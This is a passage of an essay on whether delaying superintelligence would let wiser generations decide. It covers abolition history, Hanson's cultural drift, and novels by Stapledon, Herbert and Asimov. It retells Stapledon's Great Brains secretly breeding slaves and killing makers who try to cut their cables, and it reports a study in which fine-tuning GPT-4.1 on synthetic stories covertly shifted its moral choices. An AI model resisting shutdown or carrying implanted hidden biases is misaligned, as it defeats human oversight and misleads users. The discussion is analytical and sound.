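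The best evidence against the idea that abolition was mostly luck comes from Figueroa and Fouka's *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023). They collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. To separate the effect of industry from other local differences, they used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. Places that industrialized sent more petitions. Manufacturers were the largest occupational group they could identify among the signatories of an 1806 petition from Manchester, and they tended to sign early.

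Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who had little money in slavery and who already held more universal values. In the Parliament that debated emancipation, only one manufacturer had links to plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests. Their account explains why the anti-slavery movement grew where it did, but not why it began. Being a Quaker predicted membership of the main anti-slavery society more strongly than being a manufacturer did, and industrialization doesn't explain the Quakers' beliefs.

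Their result also suggests that a society's values can change because different people gain power, without anyone becoming wiser. The blog post *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* similarly complains that MacAskill credits moral argument for what revolution, war and payments to slave owners achieved. During a delay, then, which groups grow rich from existing AI may matter more than what the average person thinks.

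None of this shows that later generations will have worse values. The historian Sean Wilentz, writing for History News Network, complains that people treat abolition as inevitable, when hardly anyone foresaw it. Brown finds it hopeful that abolition was not inevitable, because it means that progress depends on what people do. He also thinks one reform can make another more likely, as the campaign against slavery did for women's rights.

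Forethought warns that the remaining reforms may be harder, since farmed animals can't protest or strike as many past victims of injustice did. It also suggests that liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade once advanced AI leaves human labour with no economic value. A halt that kept people in work would preserve the conditions that may have helped those values spread.

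### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson expects later societies to be worse in a different way. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, compares cultures to species. When there were many cultures and harmful customs could destroy one, the survivors tended to have customs that worked. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that this selection has almost stopped. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones and then a single elite world culture, and cultures now hardly ever die because of peace and wealth. Activists also push for rapid changes that have little to do with survival. Hanson sees falling fertility as the main sign that something has gone wrong.

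On this argument, people in 2200 might have customs that made their society fragile without ever noticing. But a custom can help a society survive and still be terrible. Conquest and slavery often strengthened the societies that practised them. A reader of Hanson's post *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we'd be better off if our culture had stayed as it was in 1500, and points out that people then would have been horrified by women voting and open homosexuality.

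Hanson also seems to underestimate how much people can correct a culture without it dying out. Many governments gave up central economic planning after seeing their neighbours do better. In a review also called *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) note that theories of cultural evolution allow for "guided variation", in which people invent new norms deliberately and with foresight, whereas genetic mutations are unguided.

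The argument about variety is harder to answer. Governments could learn from their neighbours' success because the neighbours had done something different. People will find it harder to notice a mistake if the whole world adopts one AI policy and its elites share the same values, and this is true even of a worldwide ban that works.

### If a disaster chooses the successors

Waiting may also hand the decision to whoever comes out of a war or a political collapse in charge. If the century-long delay carries a 10 percent chance that reckless successors launch at a transition risk of 60 percent, all other successors must get the risk below about 6 percent for the delay to improve humanity's odds of survival. If the chance of reckless successors is 20 percent, the delay would still slightly lower those odds even if everyone else launched with no risk at all.

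Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. They think it can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people come to believe they have returned. They count a lack of institutions for peaceful cooperation among these harsh conditions. An arms treaty that collapsed amid accusations of cheating could therefore damage both values and institutions, even if nobody had cheated.

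Disasters don't always leave worse people in charge. Germany and Japan became democracies after the Second World War, and the modern human rights movement grew in the same period. But democracies had won in the West and the Pacific, and a different victor would have imposed something else.

A full collapse might also destroy the chip factories, so the survivors could not build superintelligence for a long time, whatever their values. A war that leaves one authoritarian government in control of an intact chip industry is more dangerous. Launching now carries a similar risk, since the people in charge today could be reckless. The argument favours an early launch only if today's leaders are better than their likely successors.

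### More able people and better tools

Raising a whole population's intelligence through genetic engineering would take decades, but the twentieth century offers a rough test of what it might achieve. Average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries for much of the century, mostly because of changes in schooling, health and other conditions. Science advanced enormously in those years, but there were also two world wars, and countries built enough nuclear weapons to destroy most cities. The comparison is weak because some of the gain reflects familiarity with tests, but it gives little support to the idea that higher scores bring better political judgement.

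Greater ability would probably help most with the technical side of alignment. Some people hope to improve motives directly, with drugs or genetic changes that make people more caring or fair. According to Brownstein and Kelly, Buchanan and Powell largely reject the idea that such treatments will bring moral progress. That fits Buchanan and Powell's theory that safer surroundings can widen people's concern without changing their biology. Such treatments could also contribute to lock-in if a government used them to make its citizens obedient.

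Limited AI tools could help much sooner. People could use them to check claims, find the strongest objections to their own plans, forecast the effects of a policy or monitor a treaty. If each improvement in judgement makes the next big decision a little safer, the gains could build on each other.

The same AI tools can make a bad argument more persuasive. Forethought points out that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, then ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. People may use AI advisers in the same way. They could also come to rely on the advice so much that they can no longer tell when it is wrong.

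People can partly check an AI tool's reliability on factual questions by recording its forecasts and seeing how many come true, but they can't score its moral advice this way. So they have better reason to expect limited AI to improve their understanding of the risks than to improve their values.

### By whose standard?

Almost anyone would consider later generations wiser if they were better at keeping control of AI. Whether they would also be wiser in what they did with a system they could control is harder to judge, because the answer depends more on the standard used.

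If people judge later generations by present values, any change in values looks like a loss, which gives them a reason to act before it happens. Later generations will usually approve of themselves when they judge by their own values. Forethought notes that it is trivial that history has moved towards modern values, since the people who say so are products of that history.

A more useful test is how a change came about. European judges stopped trying witches partly because they came to doubt that anyone could commit the crime. Someone from 1500 who learned the same facts could approve of the change without changing their values. Abolition also does fairly well on this test. Long before the abolitionists, lawyers in the Latin tradition had described slavery as contrary to natural law, and Wyman-McCarthy reports that most eighteenth-century Britons sensed on some level that it was wrong. Campaigners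 were partly asking people to act on a standard they already held.

Other changes do worse on this test. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Many outsiders think this is an improvement, but the same kind of pressure could just as easily have led to a worse result. The test also has limits. A devout European of 1500 might have heard every argument for accepting homosexuality and still rejected it, yet many people today are confident that acceptance is progress, so they must be relying partly on their own values and not only on how the change happened.

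Buchanan and Powell are wary of any fixed list of what counts as moral progress, because people can be wrong about morality. They treat people's ability to state, criticize and revise their norms as central to progress. Brownstein and Kelly find this too intellectual, and think the spread of a better norm can count as progress even if it involved little reasoning. They also worry that the economic forces behind wider moral concern have weakened families and communities, which people need for a good life. Later generations could therefore treat strangers more fairly but take worse care of one another.

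How long to let values change may depend on whether there are moral facts. If there are, and careful thought tends to find them, people have a reason to allow time for something like a long reflection. But Forethought warns that most people might find the truth alien and might not act on it. If there are none, Forethought expects people's views to diverge as they reflect. It compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts and cares about their own present values therefore has a reason to prefer a delay of years to one of centuries.

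### What to watch during a delay

Governments wouldn't have to guess all this in advance. The table gives some signs they could look for while they waited.

| Kind of wisdom | Signs that support waiting longer | Signs that support ending the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI safety | Researchers predict how new systems will fail, and their predictions keep improving | Years of well-funded work bring no progress, or the remaining risk is too small for more work to reduce much |
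| Values | New laws protect those who can't protest, such as farmed animals | Leaders win support by telling people to fear outsiders |
| Institutions | Inspectors find violations and governments correct them | Secret projects multiply, or officials ignore the agreed conditions for lifting a ban |
| Ability and tools | People with AI advisers make better forecasts and sometimes change their minds | People use AI mainly to defend what they already believe, and experts lose practical skills |

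The signs about safety are the easiest to act on. If the risk has stopped falling and is low, that is a good reason to launch. If it has stopped falling but is still high, launching would be very dangerous and people would gain little by waiting in the same way, so it may be better to change the research or the rules that restrict it.

Failing institutions are a harder sign to interpret, because they make waiting more dangerous but would also be in charge of the launch. If inspectors uncovered a secret project, a government might do better to try to repair the treaty than to start a race, unless it believed that repair was hopeless and its own system was fairly safe. Officials could exaggerate or ignore any of these signs to suit their own plans, which is another reason to put the conditions for ending a ban in writing.

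Values usually change too slowly for a ten-year delay to provide much evidence about whether later generations would choose more wisely. Even people close to a moral change can misjudge its speed. In 1824, the British abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery had ended within seventy years, but Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

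## Long futures in fiction and what they can show

History has no example of a society holding back a technology for ten thousand years, or of a human species designing its own replacement. Novelists have imagined both, and people who argue about the distant future often have these stories in mind.

### Eighteen kinds of human

Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over two billion years, beginning with ours. The narrator belongs to the eighteenth, the Last Men, who live on Neptune and send their history back to a writer of Einstein's time.

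Our species nearly goes extinct early in the story. It exhausts its fossil fuels and loses its civilization. Much later, a second civilization causes an underground explosion that only thirty-five people, at the North Pole, survive. Their descendants evolve into the Second Men about ten million years after that. As in Parfit's comparison, a few survivors are enough to save humanity's future, but the recovery takes more than thirty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed so far.

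The Third Men, who love music and the design of living things, build a giant brain with almost no body. It lives in a turret, where electric pumps supply it with blood. The brain takes no interest in government at first, but its advice is so good that it becomes the ruler. After three thousand years it creates about ten thousand more of its kind, and these Great Brains are the Fourth Men.

When the Great Brains order the slaughter of all useless animals, most of the Third Men rebel. They expect to win easily, since they only have to cut a few cables. But the brains' attendants refuse to help, and the brains have spent centuries secretly breeding a race of telepathic slaves, who kill almost everyone else.

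The Great Brains care only about knowledge, but having the planet to themselves brings them no closer to it. From cruel experiments on their last captives, they learn that ordinary humans valued love and art with the same clear conviction that the Brains have about knowledge. They conclude that their own understanding of values is defective and that they can't repair it, so they design the Fifth Men, who have bodies and feelings. The Brains limit the Fifth Men's lifespan to about three thousand years so that the new species won't think of itself as life's final form.

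This episode bears on the question of AI successors, though the Great Brains are living tissue. They begin with one narrow aim, kill their makers, and later work out what they themselves lack. That might encourage someone who, like Barnett, sees no reason to assume that AI successors would be worthless. But the Great Brains want to improve on themselves because they believe that beings with better values will also discover more, and a mind whose aim didn't benefit from better values would not have that reason.

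The table shows how much survives in five of the successions.

| Succession | How it happens | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| First to Second Men | Thirty-five survivors' descendants evolve over ten million years | Ancestry, but very little of the civilization |
| Third to Fourth Men | The Third Men build the Great Brains, which later kill most of them | Knowledge, but not love or art |
| Fourth to Fifth Men | The Great Brains design more balanced successors | Knowledge, along with values closer to those of earlier humans |
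| Ninth to Tenth Men | Settlers on Neptune degenerate into animals, and intelligence returns after about 300 million years | Ancestry |
| Fifteenth to Sixteenth Men | The Fifteenth Men design a species to fulfil human capacities better | Projects that one species hands directly to the next |

If persistence requires descendants who carry on humanity's projects, the Fifth and Sixteenth Men qualify, but the Tenth Men don't. The Tenth Men descend from humans the way we descend from small mammals of the dinosaurs' time, and nobody thinks those animals' way of life has persisted in ours.

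Stapledon partly restores the broken links between his eighteen human species by letting the Last Men enter the minds of the dead. The Last Men try to know and love every person who has lived, which gives earlier people something like the successors that Scheffler thinks we want. Without that power, the species would have several separate histories, joined only by biology.

Radiation from a diseased star then threatens to make the solar system uninhabitable within thirty thousand years. The Last Men decide to scatter artificial spores across the galaxy, hoping that some will evolve into intelligent life. They hate the work and would rather spend the time on art. Everything humanity has learned will be lost, and any new life will eventually die out too. The narrator fears that their labour "will at best sow for death an ampler harvest", but the Last Men continue it as a religious duty.

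Someone with the impersonal view could offer the Last Men an easy defence, that good lives are worth having even if they end. The Last Men instead compare history to a piece of music, which people judge by its whole form and not just its final moment. Lenman rejected the idea that human history needs time to reach a proper conclusion. Stapledon's version of this idea gives surprisingly little support to a longer future, because the Last Men learn to admire the sudden ending as part of the music.

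### A ban that lasts ten thousand years

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place some twenty thousand years from now. About ten thousand years before the story, people destroyed their computers and thinking machines in a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad. Religious law still forbids anyone to make a machine "in the likeness of a human mind". People trained as mentats do the calculations instead.

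In Frank Herbert's Dune novels, one character says that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, and that other people with machines then enslaved them. *Dune notes*, an online collection of passages with commentary, argues that this is why humanity turned against thinking machines, rather than the more obvious explanation that robots had tried to exterminate it. Another character, Alia, has inherited memories of the period, yet she longs for an obedient machine to advise her, which would be strange if she remembered machines that had nearly killed everyone. The robot war comes mainly from prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson wrote after Herbert's death, in which a machine called Omnius enslaves humanity.

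On this reading, solving alignment would not remove the reason for the ban. A perfectly obedient system could still leave its owners in control of everyone else, which Aguirre also fears. People who relied on it could still lose the ability to think for themselves.

Herbert's ban is far broader than the draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares' institute, which would allow small training runs. His characters avoid even simple computing devices. One reader of the novels argues that a broad taboo is easier to keep than a narrow rule, because nobody has to decide which computers are dangerous. That may be right, but the broad ban has serious drawbacks. Herbert's people live under an emperor and hereditary nobles, and they depend on a drug from a single planet for travel between the stars. The ban also doesn't hold completely, since engineers on the planet Ix keep building machines that come close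 to breaking it.

### Survival under a tyrant

In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Leto II has ruled humanity for 3,500 years. He can see the future, and he has merged his body with the larval form of a giant worm, which makes him almost impossible to kill. *Your Book Review* (2022), an essay from a contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains his plan, the Golden Path. He confines most people to their home planets and controls the only remaining supply of the drug spice. He also breeds people whom nobody with foresight can track. Leto wants someone to overthrow him, and eventually someone does. After his death, the people he bred and their descendants are supposed to flee in every direction, until no single ruler or disaster can reach all of them.

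Readers disagree about what Leto is protecting humanity from. *Your Book Review* compares him to a friendly superintelligence that holds malicious AI at bay while people learn to defend themselves. The best evidence for this reading is a vision in which Siona, a rebel Leto has been testing, sees machines hunt down the last humans in their burrows. Some readers think she is seeing an inherited memory of the Jihad. *Dune notes* reads the vision as a future that would have come about without Leto, and links it to Ixian attempts to build weapons that can hunt and adapt on their own.

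Others think the danger is a ruler like Leto's father, Paul, whose foresight drew all of humanity into one man's vision. Leto compares humankind to a single-celled creature held together by "a dangerous glue", and says there is no frontier left where anyone could hide.

The two readings are compatible. A machine or a tyrant could hunt down everyone only if everyone were within reach, so scattering people protects them from both. But the readings have different implications for a ban. A world government strong enough to ban machines forever would be a solution if machines are the only danger, but part of the problem if the danger is that everyone depends on a single ruler.

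Herbert's scattered people are safer than the space settlers Thorstad considered because nobody can find them. To make this possible, Herbert had to invent both the power to see the future and a hereditary immunity to being seen by it.

Leto's rule isn't an existential catastrophe, because it ends. If humanity lasts a million years, 3,500 years of tyranny is about a third of one percent of that time, and someone who adds up the value of lives would probably accept the tyranny in exchange for survival. Greaves and MacAskill expect longtermists to almost always have an alternative to atrocities, but Herbert rules out the alternatives. In *Children of Dune*, Leto tells his father, Paul, that the alternative is extinction, and Paul can hear that this is true.

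A reader who sides with Leto has learned that she would trade a lot of freedom for survival if she were certain that nothing else would work. That gives her no reason to support a real ruler who claims to be certain. Unlike Leto, real tyrants can't see the future, and few plan their own overthrow.

### Guardians who play safe

The rulers in Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity* (1955) are kinder than Leto and do more damage. They belong to Eternity, an organization outside ordinary time that edits history to spare people suffering. Its technicians look for the smallest change that will work. The hero, Andrew Harlan, once tampered with a mechanism so that a young man missed a lecture. As a result, the young man never took up solar engineering, a simple device arrived ten years late, and a war in the 224th century never happened.

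When Eternity's technicians remove a war or an epidemic of addiction from history, the spaceships often disappear with it, though nobody in Eternity intends to keep humans from the stars. Humans don't learn to travel between the stars until about the 125,000th century, and by then other species have settled the galaxy. People lose heart and have fewer children, and by the 150,000th century they are extinct.

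Noÿs Lambent, a woman from the far future, explains this to Harlan. She believes that anyone with the power to choose humanity's future will always choose safety, and that safety leads to mediocrity. To stop Eternity from ever existing, she plans to speed up nuclear physics so that the first atomic explosion happens in 1945 instead of the thirtieth century. She accepts a real chance that this will leave the Earth radioactive, because she expects humans to build a galactic empire first. Harlan agrees, and the two of them decide for everyone who will ever live, so Haggstrom's complaint about consent applies to them at least as well as to AI companies.

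Humanity under Eternity lasts fifteen million years, far longer than a typical mammal species, so Eternity succeeds by that standard. At ten billion people a century, that comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ lives, fifteen times Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. But their main estimate is 10²⁴, and by that measure almost all of humanity's potential lives are lost. Someone who mainly wants humanity to have a healthy future of indefinite length might think Eternity did well until the final decline.

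The delay in Asimov's novel does much more harm because other species exist. At the rate Ord gives for losing galaxies to the expansion of the universe, we would lose only about a quarter of one percent of the reachable galaxies by waiting 12.5 million years. If rivals are likely to get there first, waiting could mean losing nearly everything, but the novel is not evidence of how likely that is.

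The mistake Asimov's guardians make is more believable than his aliens. They judge each change by the harm it prevents, and hardly anyone considers the combined harm of all the changes. A government that renewed a pause on AI one year at a time could make the same mistake.

### The dragon and the last train

Bostrom wrote a story about the harm done by delay long before he wrote about the timing of superintelligence. In *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), a dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat, and later a hundred thousand. The kingdom builds a railway to deliver them, and experts study how to run it efficiently. The king's adviser on morality argues that it is human nature to be eaten by the dragon. When a small boy protests that the dragon ate his grandmother, people begin to see the adviser's speech as an excuse.

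The king then orders his engineers to build a missile, which takes twelve years. One test goes wrong and kills several hundred people in a hospital, but the work goes on. As the missile is about to launch, a young man begs the king to stop the last train because his father is on it. The king refuses, since a late train might alert the dragon. The missile kills the dragon, the father dies, and the king weeps because they could have started years earlier.

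The dragon stands for ageing, and the fable is an effective attack on the habit of calling a familiar evil natural. The dragon kills a hundred thousand people a day, so about 440 million die during the twelve years of work, and even a slightly earlier start would have saved a great many people.

The story is a poor guide to superintelligence, because its missile can't kill everyone in the kingdom. Suppose instead that it might, and that the kingdom has eight billion people. Each further year of testing lets 36.5 million people die, but it saves more than that if it reduces the chance of destroying the kingdom by about half a percentage point. The king's last decision also goes against a simple moral in favor of speed, because he lets a trainload of people die to improve the odds of success.

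The fable's adviser makes patience look foolish by defending death. Most people who want to delay superintelligence, including Yudkowsky, don't think ageing is good. A fairer version of the fable would include an engineer who hates the dragon but thinks the missile isn't ready.

### Why stories are poor evidence

In a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong, Yudkowsky named the mistake of drawing conclusions about the real world from fictional events. He explains it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he writes that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people first asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films. They knew the films weren't true but still treated them as a reasonable starting point.

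Yudkowsky objects that fiction writers state each event as fact, without a probability, and choose it because it makes a good story. People later remember the scenes almost as if they were real cases. Even someone who argues that AI will be different from the Terminator is starting from a screenwriter's idea, and may never consider possibilities unrelated to killer robots.

Detail adds to the problem, because it makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot has ten turns, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a one in a thousand chance of happening. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, but the same reasoning applies to it.

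Stapledon anticipated much of this criticism. He wrote in his preface that his work was "not science, but art", and that he had picked one thread from a tangle of equally valid possibilities. He chose for aesthetic reasons to have humanity destroy itself in the story, but hoped that it wouldn't in reality.

Fiction also leads to conflicting conclusions. Asimov's guardians ruin humanity by being cautious, whereas Leto saves it by confining everyone for 3,500 years. People in P. D. James's infertile world sink into despair, but Stapledon's Last Men, who also stop having children, face the end serenely until radiation damages their brains. The novels by James and Stapledon therefore support opposite predictions about how a real last generation would feel.

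The errors are systematic because writers need a plot. A century in which a treaty holds and inspections are routine is hard to make into a novel, so readers mostly see treaties when they fail. Herbert skips almost all of the ten thousand quiet years before *Dune*. Stapledon's narrator warns that human history was more like a sluggish river than a torrent, and that it seems fast only because he tells it quickly. Stapledon's eighteen human species appear about 110 million years apart on average.

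Writers also need characters whom readers can understand. Stapledon's narrator complains that novelists imagine a future utopia for "beings like themselves". Herbert's future still has dukes and family feuds after twenty thousand years. Even in Leto's reign, readers can follow a familiar sort of man, because the emperor keeps ordering new clones of Duncan Idaho, a soldier from the first novel. Noÿs Lambent comes from millions of years in the future, yet Harlan falls in love with her. Someone who learned about the future from these books might expect humans to stay much the same for as long as they survive.

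### What stories can test

Philosophers also invent cases, and nobody rejects Parfit's thousand-year lives for being unlikely. Noël Carroll argues in *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002) that literature can work the same way. Novels and thought experiments can both help people see what their own ideas imply, though neither supplies new facts about the world.

This defence is convincing for questions about value. Someone can decide whether the Tenth Men would satisfy her hopes for humanity without knowing whether rabbit-like animals could evolve into them. If she decides they wouldn't, she has learned that ancestry isn't what she cares about. Scheffler used James's novel this way, but he also needed to predict how people would react, and the novel is much weaker evidence for that.

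Stories can also reveal possibilities that people have overlooked. The Third Men could have switched off the Great Brains, but too many of those with access to the cables didn't want to. This is a reason to ask who would control an AI's off switch and whether they would be willing to use it, though it isn't evidence that the same thing will happen with AI. Engineers and governments can investigate those questions without the novel. Fiction is unreliable even as a guide to what is possible, since Herbert's foresight and Asimov's time travel may be impossible.

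A novel is also a messier test than a philosopher's example. Parfit changed one feature of a case at a time, whereas Herbert gives Leto foresight, loneliness and a doomed love affair all at once. A reader may forgive Leto's tyranny because she pities him. She can partly correct for this by imagining the story with one feature changed. If she would support Leto if he were certain to be right, but not if he had only a 10 percent chance, her approval depends mostly on his foresight.

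### Whether fiction changes people's concern

Stories might still affect the future by changing what people care about. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a novel about the distant future makes readers more concerned about humanity's survival, so the nearest evidence comes from related subjects.

Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, had people read short stories about climate change and compared them with people who read an unrelated story. The climate stories had small effects on beliefs and attitudes immediately afterwards, but the researchers could no longer detect these effects a month later. A long novel might have a more lasting effect, but people choose their own novels, so it is hard to tell whether a book changed its readers or attracted people who already agreed with it.

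Asking people to play a part may do more. In *Negotiating with the Future*, Kamijo and colleagues (2017) had small groups choose between more money for themselves and a better outcome for later groups. When one member had to speak for an imaginary future generation, 60 percent of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent otherwise. The later groups were other participants in the experiment, so this is weak evidence about how people would treat those living in a thousand years.

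Describing a wonderful future also had a large effect in Schubert and colleagues' surveys, but people answered immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) measures how stories influence AI assistants rather than human readers. In one experiment, researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories. In each story, one character argues either for safeguarding future generations or for helping people alive today, while another asks questions and sometimes objects. Small details, such as an old Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, link the character making the argument to either an elite university or a less prestigious one.

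The researchers made three versions of the training set. In the first, characters from elite universities always favoured the future, and in the second they always favoured the present. For the third, the researchers assigned universities at random. After training, the model answered 16 open questions about moral priorities and made 24 choices between two fictional charities. The table shows the average results from four training runs for each version, and the original model's results.

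| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters favour the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters favour the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

All three training sets contained arguments for both sides, but the model gave future-focused answers about twice as often when the elite characters favoured the future as when the researchers assigned universities at random. On the charity questions, the larger effect came when elite characters favoured the present, which made the model much less likely to choose the future-focused charity.

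The random version is a reason not to read too much into the charity results. Training on it raised the probability of choosing the future-focused charity from 16 to 69 percent, while the open answers hardly changed. Training models on neutral stories in other experiments produced similar shifts, so the arguments may not be responsible. The stories were also quite unlike novels. They had little plot, and those in a related experiment each mentioned the university objects five to eight times.

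The researchers suspect that the model picks up the views of characters who resemble the assistant it has learned to play, and that this assistant is more like someone from an elite university. In another experiment, a different model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks after training on stories in which helpful characters showed their dislike of those tasks only through body language.

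None of this shows whether reading Stapledon or Herbert changes people. But some people hope to use AI advisers to think more carefully about the long-term future. If they asked a model trained like this one whether to put future generations first, they couldn't tell that a sweatshirt had influenced its answer.
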